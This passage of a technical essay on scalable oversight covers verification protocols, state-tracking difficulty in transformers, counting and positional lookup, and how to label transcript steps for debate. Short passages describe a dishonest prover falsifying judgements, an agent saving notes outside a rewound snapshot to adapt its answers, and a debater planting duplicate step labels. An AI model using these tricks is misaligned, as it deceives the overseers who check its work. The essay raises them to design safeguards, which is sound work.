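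If ε is 1%, the verifier checks 200 answers, whether the record holds ten thousand or ten million. The result can be false only if more than 1% of the answers are wrong, and 200 random checks would miss every wrong answer at most 13% of the time. Repeating the protocol makes a miss less likely.

Random checks replace the search for the faulty step here, so nobody answers a location query. The prover still has to compute every state and find entries in its record by position.

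Robustness is hard to achieve in long chains of dependent steps. In the cup game, misreading one swap can change the final place of the ball. If the verifier has the list of swaps, the cryptographic proof prevents this problem because it covers the updates exactly. But if each of a million updates depends on a human judgement, and one false judgement is enough to change the result, 200 random checks would find it only once in 5,000 attempts. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps with accidental errors, but with three people per question, a dishonest prover would need to falsify only two of the three million answers.

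The cryptographic protocol is secure only against a prover with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against any prover, but the number of oracle questions grows with the number of levels of questions that depend on earlier answers. A chain in which each judgement depends on the one before has as many levels as judgements, so the verifier saves no oracle questions. Another protocol needs only one oracle question and no robustness, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. A database can be put into that form, but there is no reason to expect human judgement to fit it.

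*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with the verifier's ability to save an AI model's state and restore it later. The prover encodes its record so that any two different records differ in many places, but does not send it. Whenever the verifier wants to read part of the record, it rewinds the prover to the moment just after it computed the encoding and asks for that part. The prover has no memory of the verifier's other questions, so its answer cannot depend on them. Cross-examination uses the same idea by questioning separate copies of a model.

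The prover's work now grows only in proportion to the size of the computation, and the number of oracle questions is still proportional to 1/ε. In a small experiment, Guan and colleagues used an image classifier as the oracle. The computation ran the classifier on many random samples of pixels from a handwritten digit and took a majority vote. With 2^26 (about 67 million) samples, the verifier asked the oracle only about 76 questions. It took about an eighth as long as running the whole computation directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long. For fewer than about seven million samples, the verifier would have been faster running the whole computation itself.

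A majority vote is a favourable case because it is robust by design and no sample depends on an earlier one. The method also relies on rewinding everything the prover can remember. If an agent could save notes to a file outside the snapshot, it could track earlier questions and adapt its answers to them, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

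## Judging how hard a state is to track

Some states are much easier to track than others, so a designer who has listed a scheme's state queries still has to judge how hard each one is. The difficulty depends partly on length, but also on what a single update can do to the state and whether a model can merge many updates into one.

### Combining updates

Two updates in a row combine into a single update. For example, swapping the cups in places 1 and 2, and then those in places 2 and 3, moves a ball from place 1 to place 3, from 2 to 1, or from 3 to 2. Three cups can be rearranged in six ways, counting the one that moves nothing, and doing any two of these in a row has the same effect as one of the six.

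Mathematicians call a set like this a finite monoid. It has finitely many members, a rule that combines any two of them into a member of the set, and one member that changes nothing. The rule must be associative, meaning that (ab)c = a(bc), so the grouping of the updates doesn't affect the result, though their order can. The word problem of a monoid is to find the single member that a given string of members combines into. Applying that member to the starting state gives the answer to the state query.

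### Four levels of difficulty

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces a test called StateBench and sorts these word problems into four levels. Each level includes the ones above it in the table.

| Level | What an update may do | Code | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once (r-trivial) | Give a variable a value that never changes again | `let x = 4` | The governing law named in a contract |
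| Overwrite (aperiodic) | Replace a value with a new one | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | The latest status of a support ticket |
| Self-reference (soluble) | Work out the new value from the old one | `x = x + 3` | The day of the week, after moving a meeting several times |
| Swap (general finite) | Exchange the values of variables | `x, y = y, x` | Five people who trade rooms |

For an update x in a monoid M, xM is the set of everything that x followed by further updates can amount to. M is r-trivial if xM = yM only when x = y, so a process that leaves a state can never return to it. M is aperiodic if every x has some n for which x^n = x^(n+1), so repeating one update eventually stops making a difference. Setting a variable to 2 twice has the same effect as setting it once, but each flip of a light switch changes its state. M is soluble if every group inside it is soluble. A group is a monoid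 in which every update has another that undoes it, and a soluble group breaks down into simple counters.

The code is only a rough guide. A retry counter that stops at five, `x = min(x + 1, 5)`, refers to itself but is aperiodic, because six increments have the same effect as five. Swaps among three or four items are soluble, and the hardest level begins at five. StateBench's swap problems have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, and strictly speaking those with two or four belong one level down. A state is also at most soluble if the order of the updates never matters, since then only the number of updates of each kind affects the result.

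The theory covers processes with a fixed, finite number of possible states. An agent that can keep creating files has no such limit, and the StateBench paper leaves unlimited numbers of variables for later work. Still, the whole state is at least as hard to track as any part of it, so a designer can classify the hardest finite part and treat its difficulty as a minimum for the whole.

For a messy process, it may be easier to measure sensitivity than to do the algebra. One way is to change a variable's value at each step in turn and count the steps where the change could affect the final output. In the StateBench problems, the median is 8% of steps for write-once and overwriting tasks, but about 75% for self-reference and swaps. In an overwriting task, a later value usually replaces an early mistake, whereas a mistake in a running total stays. Samples from CruxEval, a set of small Python programs,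 cluster at both extremes, so ordinary code contains plenty of state that is hard to track.

### Taking a process apart

In 1965 Krohn and Rhodes proved that a chain of very simple machines can reproduce any finite monoid. Each machine in the chain reads the current update together with the states of the machines before it. The chain needs only two types of machine:

- a flip-flop, which is a memory cell that an update can set to a, set to b or leave alone
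- a simple group, which is a reversible process that does not break down any further. It is either a counter that goes back to zero after a prime number of steps, or something more complicated in which order matters.

Breaking a process into parts is a little like factoring a number into primes, although the list of parts is not unique. The four levels differ in which parts a process needs. Write-once tasks need only flip-flops that can never be reset. Overwriting needs full flip-flops, self-reference needs counters as well, and the hardest level needs the simple groups in which the order of operations matters.

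Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) explain in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that the three-cup game can be tracked with two counters. One records whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, and the other counts modulo 3, in a direction set by the first. For a single ball, swapping cups i and j moves it from place p to place i + j − p, modulo 3, where 0 means place 3. The ball's final place is therefore the sum of the two place numbers in the last swap, minus the sum for the swap before it, plus the sum for the one before that, and so on, with the starting place as the last term in the alternation.

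The example in the introduction had four swaps: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 1 and 2, then 1 and 3. Their sums are 3, 5, 3 and 4, and the ball started in place 1. The formula gives 4 − 3 + 5 − 3 + 1 = 4, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, matching the ball's final place. This calculation doesn't require following the ball step by step, because each swap contributes its own term and a network can add all the terms at once.

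No formula of this kind exists for five cups. Their 120 possible rearrangements form a group called S5. The 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps form a simple group in which order matters, so no chain of flip-flops and counters can reproduce it.

### Why five cups may be too hard for one pass

Circuit complexity lets us state this difference as a limit on transformers. A problem belongs to one of the three classes below if it has a suitable circuit for each input length n and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

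- AC0 has constant depth. Its gates are AND, OR and NOT, and AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs.
- TC0 also has constant depth, but adds threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a given number of their inputs are 1. These gates make it possible to count.
- NC1 has gates with at most two inputs, and its depth may grow in proportion to log n.

AC0 is contained in TC0, and TC0 in NC1. The overwriting level is exactly the set of finite-state problems in AC0, and every finite-state problem is in NC1.

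The argument about transformers has three steps:

1. A transformer with a fixed number of layers lies in TC0 if its numbers have about log n bits for an input of n tokens. Its main operation is to add up many numbers at once, which threshold gates can do in constant depth. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this in 2023.
2. The word problem of S5 is complete for NC1, which means that every problem in NC1 can be turned into a question about shuffling five objects. Barrington proved this in 1986.
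3. A transformer of this kind that solved S5 at every length would therefore put all of NC1 inside TC0, and the two classes would be the same.

Barrington's proof uses shuffles of five cups to test whether two statements, P and Q, are both true. Given two shuffles, a and b, it performs a if P is true, then b if Q is true, then undoes a if P is true, then undoes b if Q is true. If either statement is false, the shuffles cancel and the cups end where they began. If both are true, a suitable choice of a and b leaves every cup in a new place. The position of a ball under one of the cups therefore shows whether P and Q are both true. The combined shuffle can also serve as a or b in a larger formula, so a formula d levels deep needs at most 4^d shuffles. With four cups or fewer, every combined shuffle cancels after a few levels of nesting.

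The last step assumes that TC0 and NC1 are different, which *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes as widely believed but unproven. Recent progress in complexity theory has not settled the question. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow discusses Anthropic's computer-checked proof of a long-standing conjecture about algebraic circuits and writes that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

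### How much this limits a real model

The argument depends on an unproved conjecture and concerns one network that must be right at every length. For any particular length, such as 64 swaps, a large enough network can track the state, but the theorem doesn't give the required size. The theorem also concerns a single forward pass, so it doesn't apply to a model that first writes out the intermediate states.

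A network whose depth can grow with input length needs little extra depth, because it can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on. The table shows this for the eight swaps from the debate example: 1 and 3, 3 and 5, 2 and 4, 4 and 5, 1 and 4, 1 and 2, 3 and 5, and 2 and 5.

| Round | Swaps combined | Where balls from places 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 end up |
|---|---|---|
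| 1 | 1 to 2 | 5, 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 1, 5, 3, 2, 4 |
| 1 | 5 to 6 | 4, 1, 3, 2, 5 |
| 1 | 7 to 8 | 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | 4, 1, 2, 5, 3 |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | 5, 3, 4, 1, 2 |

The ball that started in place 1 correctly ends in place 5. The method has to track all five places, even though the question is about one ball, because it merges the later swaps before it has computed where the ball will be.

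Twenty rounds cover about a million updates, so if a transformer needed five layers for each round, a hundred layers would be enough. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that depth proportional to log n is necessary and sufficient for finite-state problems of length n. But Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (*The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, 2026) point out that the proof only shows that such networks exist, and training may not find them. In the StateBench experiments, transformers with 275 million parameters did not fully learn the swap level even at the lengths they trained on.

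Merging also requires a short description of the combined effect of many updates. For five cups, the description is a list of five places. For a state of 20 yes-or-no facts that an update can change in any way, it is a table with about a million rows. If each step of an agent's run depends on a judgement about everything that has happened so far, there may be no short description at all, and the depth would have to grow with the number of steps.

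Repeating one known update is much easier than applying a different one each time. The five-item permutation in the amplification example returns every item to its place after five applications, so thirteen applications have the same effect as three, and a thousand have no effect. A model that knows this permutation only has to count applications modulo five, which is a soluble task. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, however, the question supplied the permutation, which had up to 64 items, so the model also had to work out its cycles.

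Another limit does not depend on any conjecture. In most language models, no position in the text can draw on later positions. In *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer with only attention layers. They proved that, given a shuffled list and a description of the shuffle, it cannot restore the original order within the positions it already has, however many layers it has, because at least one item would have to move to an earlier position. If the list is followed by blank tokens, one for each item, two layers are enough. A designer can easily avoid the problem by giving the steps in order or leaving room after them.

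### Precision and recurrent models

The hierarchy can also be used to compare architectures. The StateBench paper combines earlier theorems with new ones to work out which levels each architecture can handle at every length. For transformers, this depends on precision, meaning how many bits the network uses for each number.

| Network | Precision | States it can track at every length |
|---|---|---|
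| Transformer with ordinary attention | Fixed | Write-once, plus some overwriting under certain rounding rules |
| Transformer with ordinary attention | Fixed, except inside the attention sum | Some overwriting tasks, but not all |
| Transformer with ordinary attention | About log n bits | No swap-level task, if TC0 and NC1 differ. Nobody knows whether it can handle all self-reference |
| Transformer with averaging hard attention | About log n bits | Everything up to self-reference, and nothing more if TC0 and NC1 differ |
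| Gated DeltaNet, write strength up to 1 | Fixed | All overwriting and some self-reference |
| Gated DeltaNet, write strength up to 2 | Fixed | All four levels |

Averaging hard attention is a simplification that theorists use, in which a token attends only to the best-matching places and weights them equally.

Precision matters because an overwriting task requires the most recent value. To check whether a variable has ever been written to, an attention layer only has to find a write anywhere in the text. To find the latest write, it must also tell later positions from earlier ones, and longer texts have more positions to tell apart. In the proof for hard attention, each key (the list of numbers that attention matches against) includes a small term that grows with position, so that attention selects the last write. Overwriting tasks therefore involve some positional indexing even when the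 question never mentions a step number.

In the proof, a counter that wraps around at a prime p takes eight layers, while a flip-flop takes one. By the same construction, the three-cup game, which has two counters, would need at most 16 layers. The alternating-sum formula suggests that fewer would be enough.

It isn't obvious which row describes a real model. A model stores each number in a fixed number of bits, which suggests using the top of the table. But a 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, so the rows with log n bits may be a better guide for short transcripts.

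Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent network, which means that it carries a memory forward from token to token. The memory is a matrix S, and each token changes it by the rule

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_t^T.

Here k is a unit vector that acts as an address, v is the value to write there, α controls how much of the old memory fades, and β is the write strength. When β = 1, the rule overwrites what was at the address with v. When β = 2, the part in brackets becomes a reflection. With k = (1, −1)/√2, v = 0 and no fading, it swaps the first two rows of the memory. Because one step can carry out a swap, the version that allows β up to 2 can handle every level. Adding attention layers gives it no further power to track finite states, although attention may still help with lookups.

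Limiting β to 1 rules out reflections, and an earlier proof showed that a network with this limit cannot tell whether a count is odd or even if its arithmetic is exact. The StateBench paper shows that rounding can make this possible. When every product is rounded to two decimal places, one choice of k makes the memory alternate forever between (0.12, 0.15) and (0.11, 0.16), so it records whether the count is odd or even. Elsewhere, the paper describes networks with this limit as restricted to aperiodic tasks, which contradicts its own theorem. Their exact place in the hierarchy is still open.

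### What trained transformers do inside a pass

In 2023 Liu, Ash and colleagues showed that a transformer can simulate a finite-state process with far fewer layers than the process has steps. They called such solutions shortcuts. One shortcut combines updates in pairs, as in the eight-swap table. Li and colleagues then examined whether trained models use this shortcut.

They started with Pythia-160M, a small language model, and generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements, for three objects and for five. They trained the model on 90% of the sequences to give the arrangement after every step, and kept the rest for analysis. To find out what information was present at each layer, they used probing, which trains a simple classifier to read the state from the layer's activations (the numbers inside the network). To test whether the model used that information, they used activation patching.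 They ran the model on an altered input, replaced some of its activations with those from the original input, and checked whether the original answer came back.

Li and colleagues found that the number of steps the probe could read grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as it would if the model were combining steps in pairs. They found no evidence that the model followed the objects one step at a time, which would have added only one step per layer. They also found no sign of a solution that uses the same few layers for sequences of any length, although one exists for three objects.

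The models consistently learned one of two mechanisms:

- In the associative mechanism, each layer combines neighbouring blocks of updates and doubles the number of steps covered. The middle layers then hold the effects of blocks, and the state itself appears only once a block reaches back to the start.
- In the parity-associative mechanism, early layers first work out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible arrangements. Later layers find the rest by combining blocks.

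Chance strongly influences which mechanism a model learns. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity mechanisms, and some that learned different mechanisms differed only in the order of their training data. Pythia models tended towards the associative mechanism if they had already been trained on text and towards the parity mechanism if they had not. Training a model first to predict only parity (odd or even) pushed it towards the parity mechanism.

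Models with the associative mechanism generally stayed accurate on longer sequences, although the accuracy of both kinds dropped steeply past a certain length. As sequences got longer, parity models began to get the arrangement wrong while still correctly identifying whether it was odd or even. So two models with the same score on short sequences may break down at different lengths, and a verifier that checks only some simple property of a state may miss the error. Li and colleagues caution that their measurements are consistent with these mechanisms but do not prove them, and that models may track states in ordinary language some other way.

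A model may work out a state correctly and still be unable to use it later in the same pass. Each layer reads only from shallower layers, so a state that depends on the previous state has to sit in a deeper layer. Mozer and colleagues argue that states therefore move deeper into the network as a process goes on, until no layers are left, and that the shallow layers cannot reach them there.

They illustrate this with a story about Fred, who takes the day off, picks up a fishing pole and drives to the bank. Lepori and colleagues found in 2025 that in Gemma 2 9B, "bank" was still ambiguous in the shallow layers, while the deep layers represented it as a river bank. The shallow layers at later words can't use that result. In a similar conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on footwear for a river bank, then replied that the bank very likely had an ATM. Newer models make this mistake much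 less often.

Merging updates slows the state's rise through the layers but does not stop it. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times, does not stop it either, because the state still moves up with every dependent step. Mozer and colleagues conclude that to handle any kind of update over an unlimited number of steps, a network has to feed the state back from deep layers to shallow ones as it reads. Training must then process the text in sequence, which loses much of the speed that made transformers practical. Gated DeltaNet avoids most of this slowdown because its updates are linear and so can be merged in parallel, but it cannot apply an arbitrary update in a single step.

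## Choosing how steps are numbered and found

Nobody has to work out the state after step 400 if a transcript already gives it, but the model still has to find the entry. How hard that is depends on how the question refers to the step. A designer can choose among three kinds of address:

- **Ordinal position**, such as "the 400th step". The transcript needs no preparation, but the model has to count.
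- **A label** beside each step, such as "Step 400:". The model only has to find the matching label.
- **Content**, such as a phrase quoted from the step. The model has to find the same words, and whoever asks must already know what the step says.

Attention finds information by matching it, so it works well with labels and quotations. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, Gemini 2.5 Flash accurately answered simple factual questions wherever the fact appeared in a document, even when the document nearly filled the model's context window. Models can fail to find items by ordinal position in far shorter texts. In *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, answering without reasoning, was wrong 27% of the time when asked for the second-to-last letter in a list of four.

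### Why a token's position is not a step number

Many language models encode position with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. Attention compares a query, which describes what the current token is looking for, with another token's key. RoPE splits both into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position t and a key at position s, the attention score is

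score(t, s) = Σ_c q_c^T R((s − t)θ_c) k_c.

Here q_c and k_c are the arrows for pair c, R(φ) is a rotation by the angle φ, and θ_c is the angle per token. If the query and key have d numbers each, θ_c = b^(−2(c−1)/d), where the base b is often 10,000. The first pair turns by one radian per token, and later pairs turn more slowly.

The formula depends only on the distance s − t, because turning both arrows by the same angle leaves the angle between them unchanged. A query at token 12,000 and a key at token 11,970 get the same score as an identical query and key at tokens 1,030 and 1,000. RoPE therefore encodes how many tokens back something is, which helps the model find the previous word but doesn't give it a step number.

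Even an exact token number would not be enough to find a step, because steps vary in length. Suppose steps average 30 tokens with a standard deviation of 15, and their lengths are independent. The starting point of step 400 then has a standard deviation of about 300 tokens, or the average length of ten steps. Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a small example of the same problem in *Contextual Position Encoding*. They showed GPT-4 two sentences from *Alice in Wonderland* and asked how many times the last one mentions "Alice". GPT-4 answered once, but the name is only in the first sentence.

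### Counting with an average

To find the 400th step when the steps aren't labeled, a model has to number each step and then match the 400 in the question to the right number. *Contextual Counting* (2024) shows how part of this can work. In its small transformers, which had no position encoding, tokens attended to the delimiters between regions of the text, which gave each token a tag for its region. With a thousand regions, the tags would have to be very precise.

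A transformer can count steps with uniform attention, which gives every relevant token the same weight. Attention weights add up to 1, so the layer produces an average instead of a sum. Suppose the first token carries a 1, the marker at the start of each step carries a 0, and attention ignores everything else. After n steps, the average is 1/(n + 1), and later parts of the network have to recover n from it.

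These averages soon become too close together to tell apart. After 999 steps the average is 1/1000, and after 1,000 steps it is 1/1001, a difference of about 10^-6. Many models store their numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values near 0.001 are about 8 × 10^-6 apart. All the fractions from 1/997 to 1/1004 round to the same value, so those eight counts can't be distinguished. The first two fractions to merge are 1/190 and 1/191. Storing the count itself as one number would help only a little, since bfloat16 has no value between 256 and 258.

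Two papers from 2024 showed that long inputs cause this kind of trouble. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studied how a model counts the occurrences of one token. A single layer can keep a separate tally for every token, but the tallies interfere with one another if the vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions in each token's representation. The model can instead attend only to matching tokens, but then it has to invert a fraction like the one above. The researchers proved that, to invert it, a standard feed-forward network (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) must grow in width in proportion to the length of the text.

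Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved that when a text ends in a repeated token, one more repetition changes the final representation less and less as the text grows. The proof assumes that information about position fades with distance. Once the change is too small for the number format to record, the model must give the same answer with or without the extra repetition. In Gemma 7B, the difference came close to that limit after about 50 repeated digits. When asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero, Gemini 1.5 began to answer "one" at around 300 digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept Gemma's representations distinct. Counting is therefore hard in a transcript with many identical steps in a row, and labels help by making the steps different.

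*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) analyses one attention layer that must count correctly up to L after rounding. Without normalization, a step that rescales the network's numbers, the length (magnitude) of the largest parameter vectors must grow in proportion to L. With normalization after attention, it must grow as L^(3/2), or as L^(3/4) if the network can also learn a scale factor. Going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 would require vectors about 10, 32 or 6 times as long, respectively. Using a separate output for every possible count avoids this growth, but the number of outputs then grows with L. These results assume exact arithmetic and show which networks exist, but they don't show that training finds them.

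### Counts inside trained models

Trained models can avoid the limit of a single number by representing a count with many numbers. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. The model represents the counts from 1 to 150 along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, so neighbouring counts can stay distinct without very large numbers. Several attention heads (parallel units within a layer) each supply part of the curve.

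The count is still approximate at first. A classifier applied after an early layer was typically off by about five characters, and the internal features for large counts covered wider ranges than those for small ones. The count also restarts at every line break. A designer could similarly divide a transcript into sections of 50 steps and ask for "section 8, step 50" instead of step 400. Gurnee and colleagues studied characters, though, so this would need testing on steps.

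A model may miscount a short list even when its activations contain the right count. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on lists of 3 to 15 items. On lists of common words, Qwen 2.5 32B was always right for ten items but right only 5% of the time for eleven, when it usually gave a nearby even number instead. Llama 3.1 70B tended to undercount. When the models were wrong, a simple classifier could still read the true count from their activations in 85% to 96% of cases.

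Dai and Fan found something similar in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They could read the count at every depth they examined, but on sequences of mixed items it did not reach the answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also traces miscounting to this kind of routing failure. However, a model may not use a count that researchers can read from its activations. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), Shan, Hu and colleagues could read the running count at each record in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but pushing the activations along the direction they had read it from did not reliably change the answer.

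For at least some newer models, finding an item by its position is harder than counting the list. Zhang and colleagues gave each model three worked examples, which may be why their models counted better than those of Ait Hou and colleagues. Qwen3.5 9B counted lists of up to 20 letters almost perfectly. At 20 letters, it found the nth letter from the start 83.9% of the time and the nth from the end 16.1% of the time.

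The researchers speculate that the model tags each item with its number as it reads, so it can answer a question that counts from the start by matching the number, but has to subtract to answer one that counts from the end. Whatever the cause, a designer who must use ordinal positions should count from the start.

### Counting by writing a list

Written reasoning helps models find an item by its position because it replaces one count with a series of smaller searches. Shan and colleagues hid ten records in a text of 10,000 tokens and asked models for the kth. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B was right 13% of the time, little better than picking a record at random, and Gemma-4-E4B 26%. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B reached 98% and Gemma-4-E4B 78%.

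In the main experiment, where the models had to count the records, a model that answered immediately spread its attention over all of them, while a model that reasoned attended to one record at a time and wrote it down before moving on to the next.

The researchers then tested how a model tracks its position, using a plain bulleted list instead of the built-in reasoning mode. When they copied the activations for one item on the model's list onto the item before, Qwen skipped ahead in 25 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. The copied activations contained both the item's content and the model's progress through the list, so the model may have been looking up whatever followed the item it had just written. If so, a transcript full of identical items could make it lose track of its position.

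Every extra item is another chance to skip or repeat one. Shan and colleagues approximate the chance of a correct count as (1 − γ)^N, where γ is the chance of missing any one of N items. If a model misses one step in a thousand, it reaches the 400th step correctly only 67% of the time.

### Changing the position encoding

Researchers have also tried to build better addresses into the network. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, start from a weakness in RoPE. In terms of the lengths μ and starting angles φ of the arrows, each pair contributes

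μ_q μ_k cos((s − t)θ_c + φ_k − φ_q).

The angles φ depend on content, so the content of two tokens changes the distance at which they match best. The PoPE method removes φ_k − φ_q from the formula, so content affects only the lengths.

Small transformers trained with RoPE correctly answered 11% of questions such as which character is three places to the left of "z" in a string, while those trained with PoPE answered 95% correctly. But PoPE still measures distance in tokens, and every character in this task was one token, so the models never had to handle steps of different lengths.

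Contextual position encoding, or CoPE, is the method that Golovneva and colleagues propose for counting larger units. For a current token i and an earlier token k, the model computes a gate g_ik between 0 and 1, which determines how much token k adds to the count. The distance from token i back to token j is then

p_ij = Σ_(k=j to i) g_ik.

If the gate is 1 at the start of each step and 0 everywhere else, p counts steps. From the end of a 1,000-step transcript, step 400 is at distance 601, so a model asked for the 400th step would still have to convert 400 to 601. The gates must also be very accurate. If steps average 30 tokens, about 18,000 tokens separate step 400 from the end, and a stray gate value of 0.001 on each would shift the count by 18 steps.

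CoPE did well in small tests. In one, a two-layer model had to copy 256 tokens while skipping the blanks between them. With more or fewer blanks than in training, the CoPE model made no errors, while the RoPE model got every sequence wrong.

In position coupling, the designer gives the same position number to tokens that belong together. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2025) applied this to running parity, the task on which the models of Ebrahimi and colleagues failed after about twenty bits, by giving each input bit the same number as its output. The model was almost perfect on strings of up to 100 bits, whereas the best alternatives with the same written steps stayed accurate only up to about 35.

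All of these methods require training the model with a different encoding. A designer using an already trained model can get a similar effect by writing labels in the text.

### Labels and how to protect them

A label works best in front of its step, because the tokens of an entry usually cannot draw on text that comes after them.

Even with a unique name to search for, a model may partly rely on position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by "Who loves pie?" They exchanged activations between different versions of a list and found three ways in which models retrieve the answer:

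- The positional mechanism notes that "pie" is in the second group and fetches the person from that group.
- The lexical mechanism goes from "pie" to the name bound to it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which an earlier part of the network has already found.

The researchers found this mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In a test on Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, the positional mechanism was sharp at both ends of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and its signal spread to neighbouring groups. The other two mechanisms pointed to single groups and corrected the positional signal. But adding filler text between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. An overseer should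 therefore check that the model has returned the requested label along with the entry, because a wrong entry may well come from a neighbouring step.

Labels also fail if they are not unique. A dishonest debater who writes its own labels could include two entries called "Step 400" and rely on whichever suits its argument. Duplicates can also arise by accident, for example when an agent prints a log file containing "Step 401:".

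The simplest protection is to have an ordinary program label each entry after the debater or agent has written it. The program can add a random suffix, as in "Step 400-k7f", so that nobody can guess a label in advance. It should also keep a list of the labels, so that an overseer who knows only the number 400 can look up the suffix.

### When a quotation is enough

A quotation can identify a step without labels, but only if the quoted text appears only once. *Rank, Don't Regress* (2026) describes a small model that picks an item on a screen from an instruction in Urdu. When the instruction named the item's text, whenever the model erred, it picked a different item with the same text. When the instruction gave an ordinal position, such as the fourth link, the model got only 50 of 101 right. It scored each item separately, without access to the whole list, so this is an extreme case of missing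 ordinal information.

Picking the latest of several identical phrases is also difficult. Golovneva and colleagues show why with a simplified attention layer that scores content and position separately. Suppose a phrase gains Δ points for matching and loses at least δ points for each token of distance. Once the phrase is more than Δ/δ tokens back, the most recent token scores higher even if it is irrelevant. With Δ = 10 and δ = 0.01, this happens after 1,000 tokens.

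A longer quotation is less likely to be ambiguous, but it must be exact. If a debater paraphrases, the model may find a similar step instead of the intended one. A program can check whether the quoted words are in the transcript, as some past debate experiments did.

### The three addresses on one transcript

Suppose a transcript records 1,000 random swaps among five cups, one of which hides a ball. Each entry gives the swap and the ball's new place, followed by a comment of varying length. Entries average 30 tokens, so the transcript has about 30,000. The table assumes that a model misses one search in a thousand and that its misses are independent.

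| | Ordinal position | Label | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "the 400th entry" | "the entry labelled Step 400" | "the entry that begins with these words" |
| Model's task | Pass 399 entries and stop at the next | Find one label | Find one phrase |
| Preparation | None | About 4,000 extra tokens, at four per label | None, but the asker must have read the entry |
| Likely error | A nearby entry | The wrong one of two entries with the same label | Another entry with the same words |
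| Chance of success | 67%, if the model lists the entries as it counts | 99.9%, if the label is unique | 99.9%, if the phrase is unique |
| Check by a program | Count the entries | Confirm that every label occurs once and in order | Confirm that the phrase occurs once |

Without the comments, quoting an entry would be a poor way to identify a step. Five cups allow ten swaps, and the ball can end up in five places, so there are only 50 possible entries and each occurs about 20 times. A debater would have to quote four entries in a row for the passage to be unique about 98% of the time.

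The debate protocol also limits how steps can be numbered and found. In the halving protocol, the debate moves to step 500, then to step 250 or 750, before anyone has read those entries, so labels that contain the step number fit best. In cross-examination, debater B has already read the faulty entry and can give both its label and a quotation from it. If the two point to different entries, a program can reject the objection before the verifier reads anything.

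## Choosing where the state is computed and kept

A lookup works only if something has already computed the state and written it down. When a process is too long for one forward pass, a designer can have the model work through the steps in written reasoning, have it hand parts of the process to copies of itself that start with a fresh context, or have a program outside the model hold and update the state.

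### Written reasoning

Every token a model writes adds a forward pass, and later passes can read that token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* how much expressive power this adds for an input of n tokens.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with about log n bits of memory |
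| In proportion to n | Every finite-state process, including the five-cup game |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A logarithmic number of tokens is very few, about ten for a thousand swaps, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem where so few would help. Their general result is

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors on the right.

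TIME(t) is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in t steps, and CoT(t) is the set that some transformer can solve with t intermediate tokens. Every problem in TIME(t) is also in CoT(t), and a Turing machine can solve every problem in CoT(t) in not much more than t² + n² steps, where n is the input length.

For the five cups, the model writes the state after each swap. Each pass reads the last state, finds the next swap and applies it. Finding the next swap requires positional indexing. An average over the first i tokens turns a count of x into x/i, so the same count gives different values at different positions. The proof cancels the i by rescaling the four numbers (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) to a vector of length one, so equal counts match exactly from any position. But the counts 999 and 1,000 then fall short of a perfect match by about 5 × 10^-13, a difference far too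 small for a 16-bit number to record. The proof assumes that precision grows with the input, so it shows what is possible with precise enough arithmetic.

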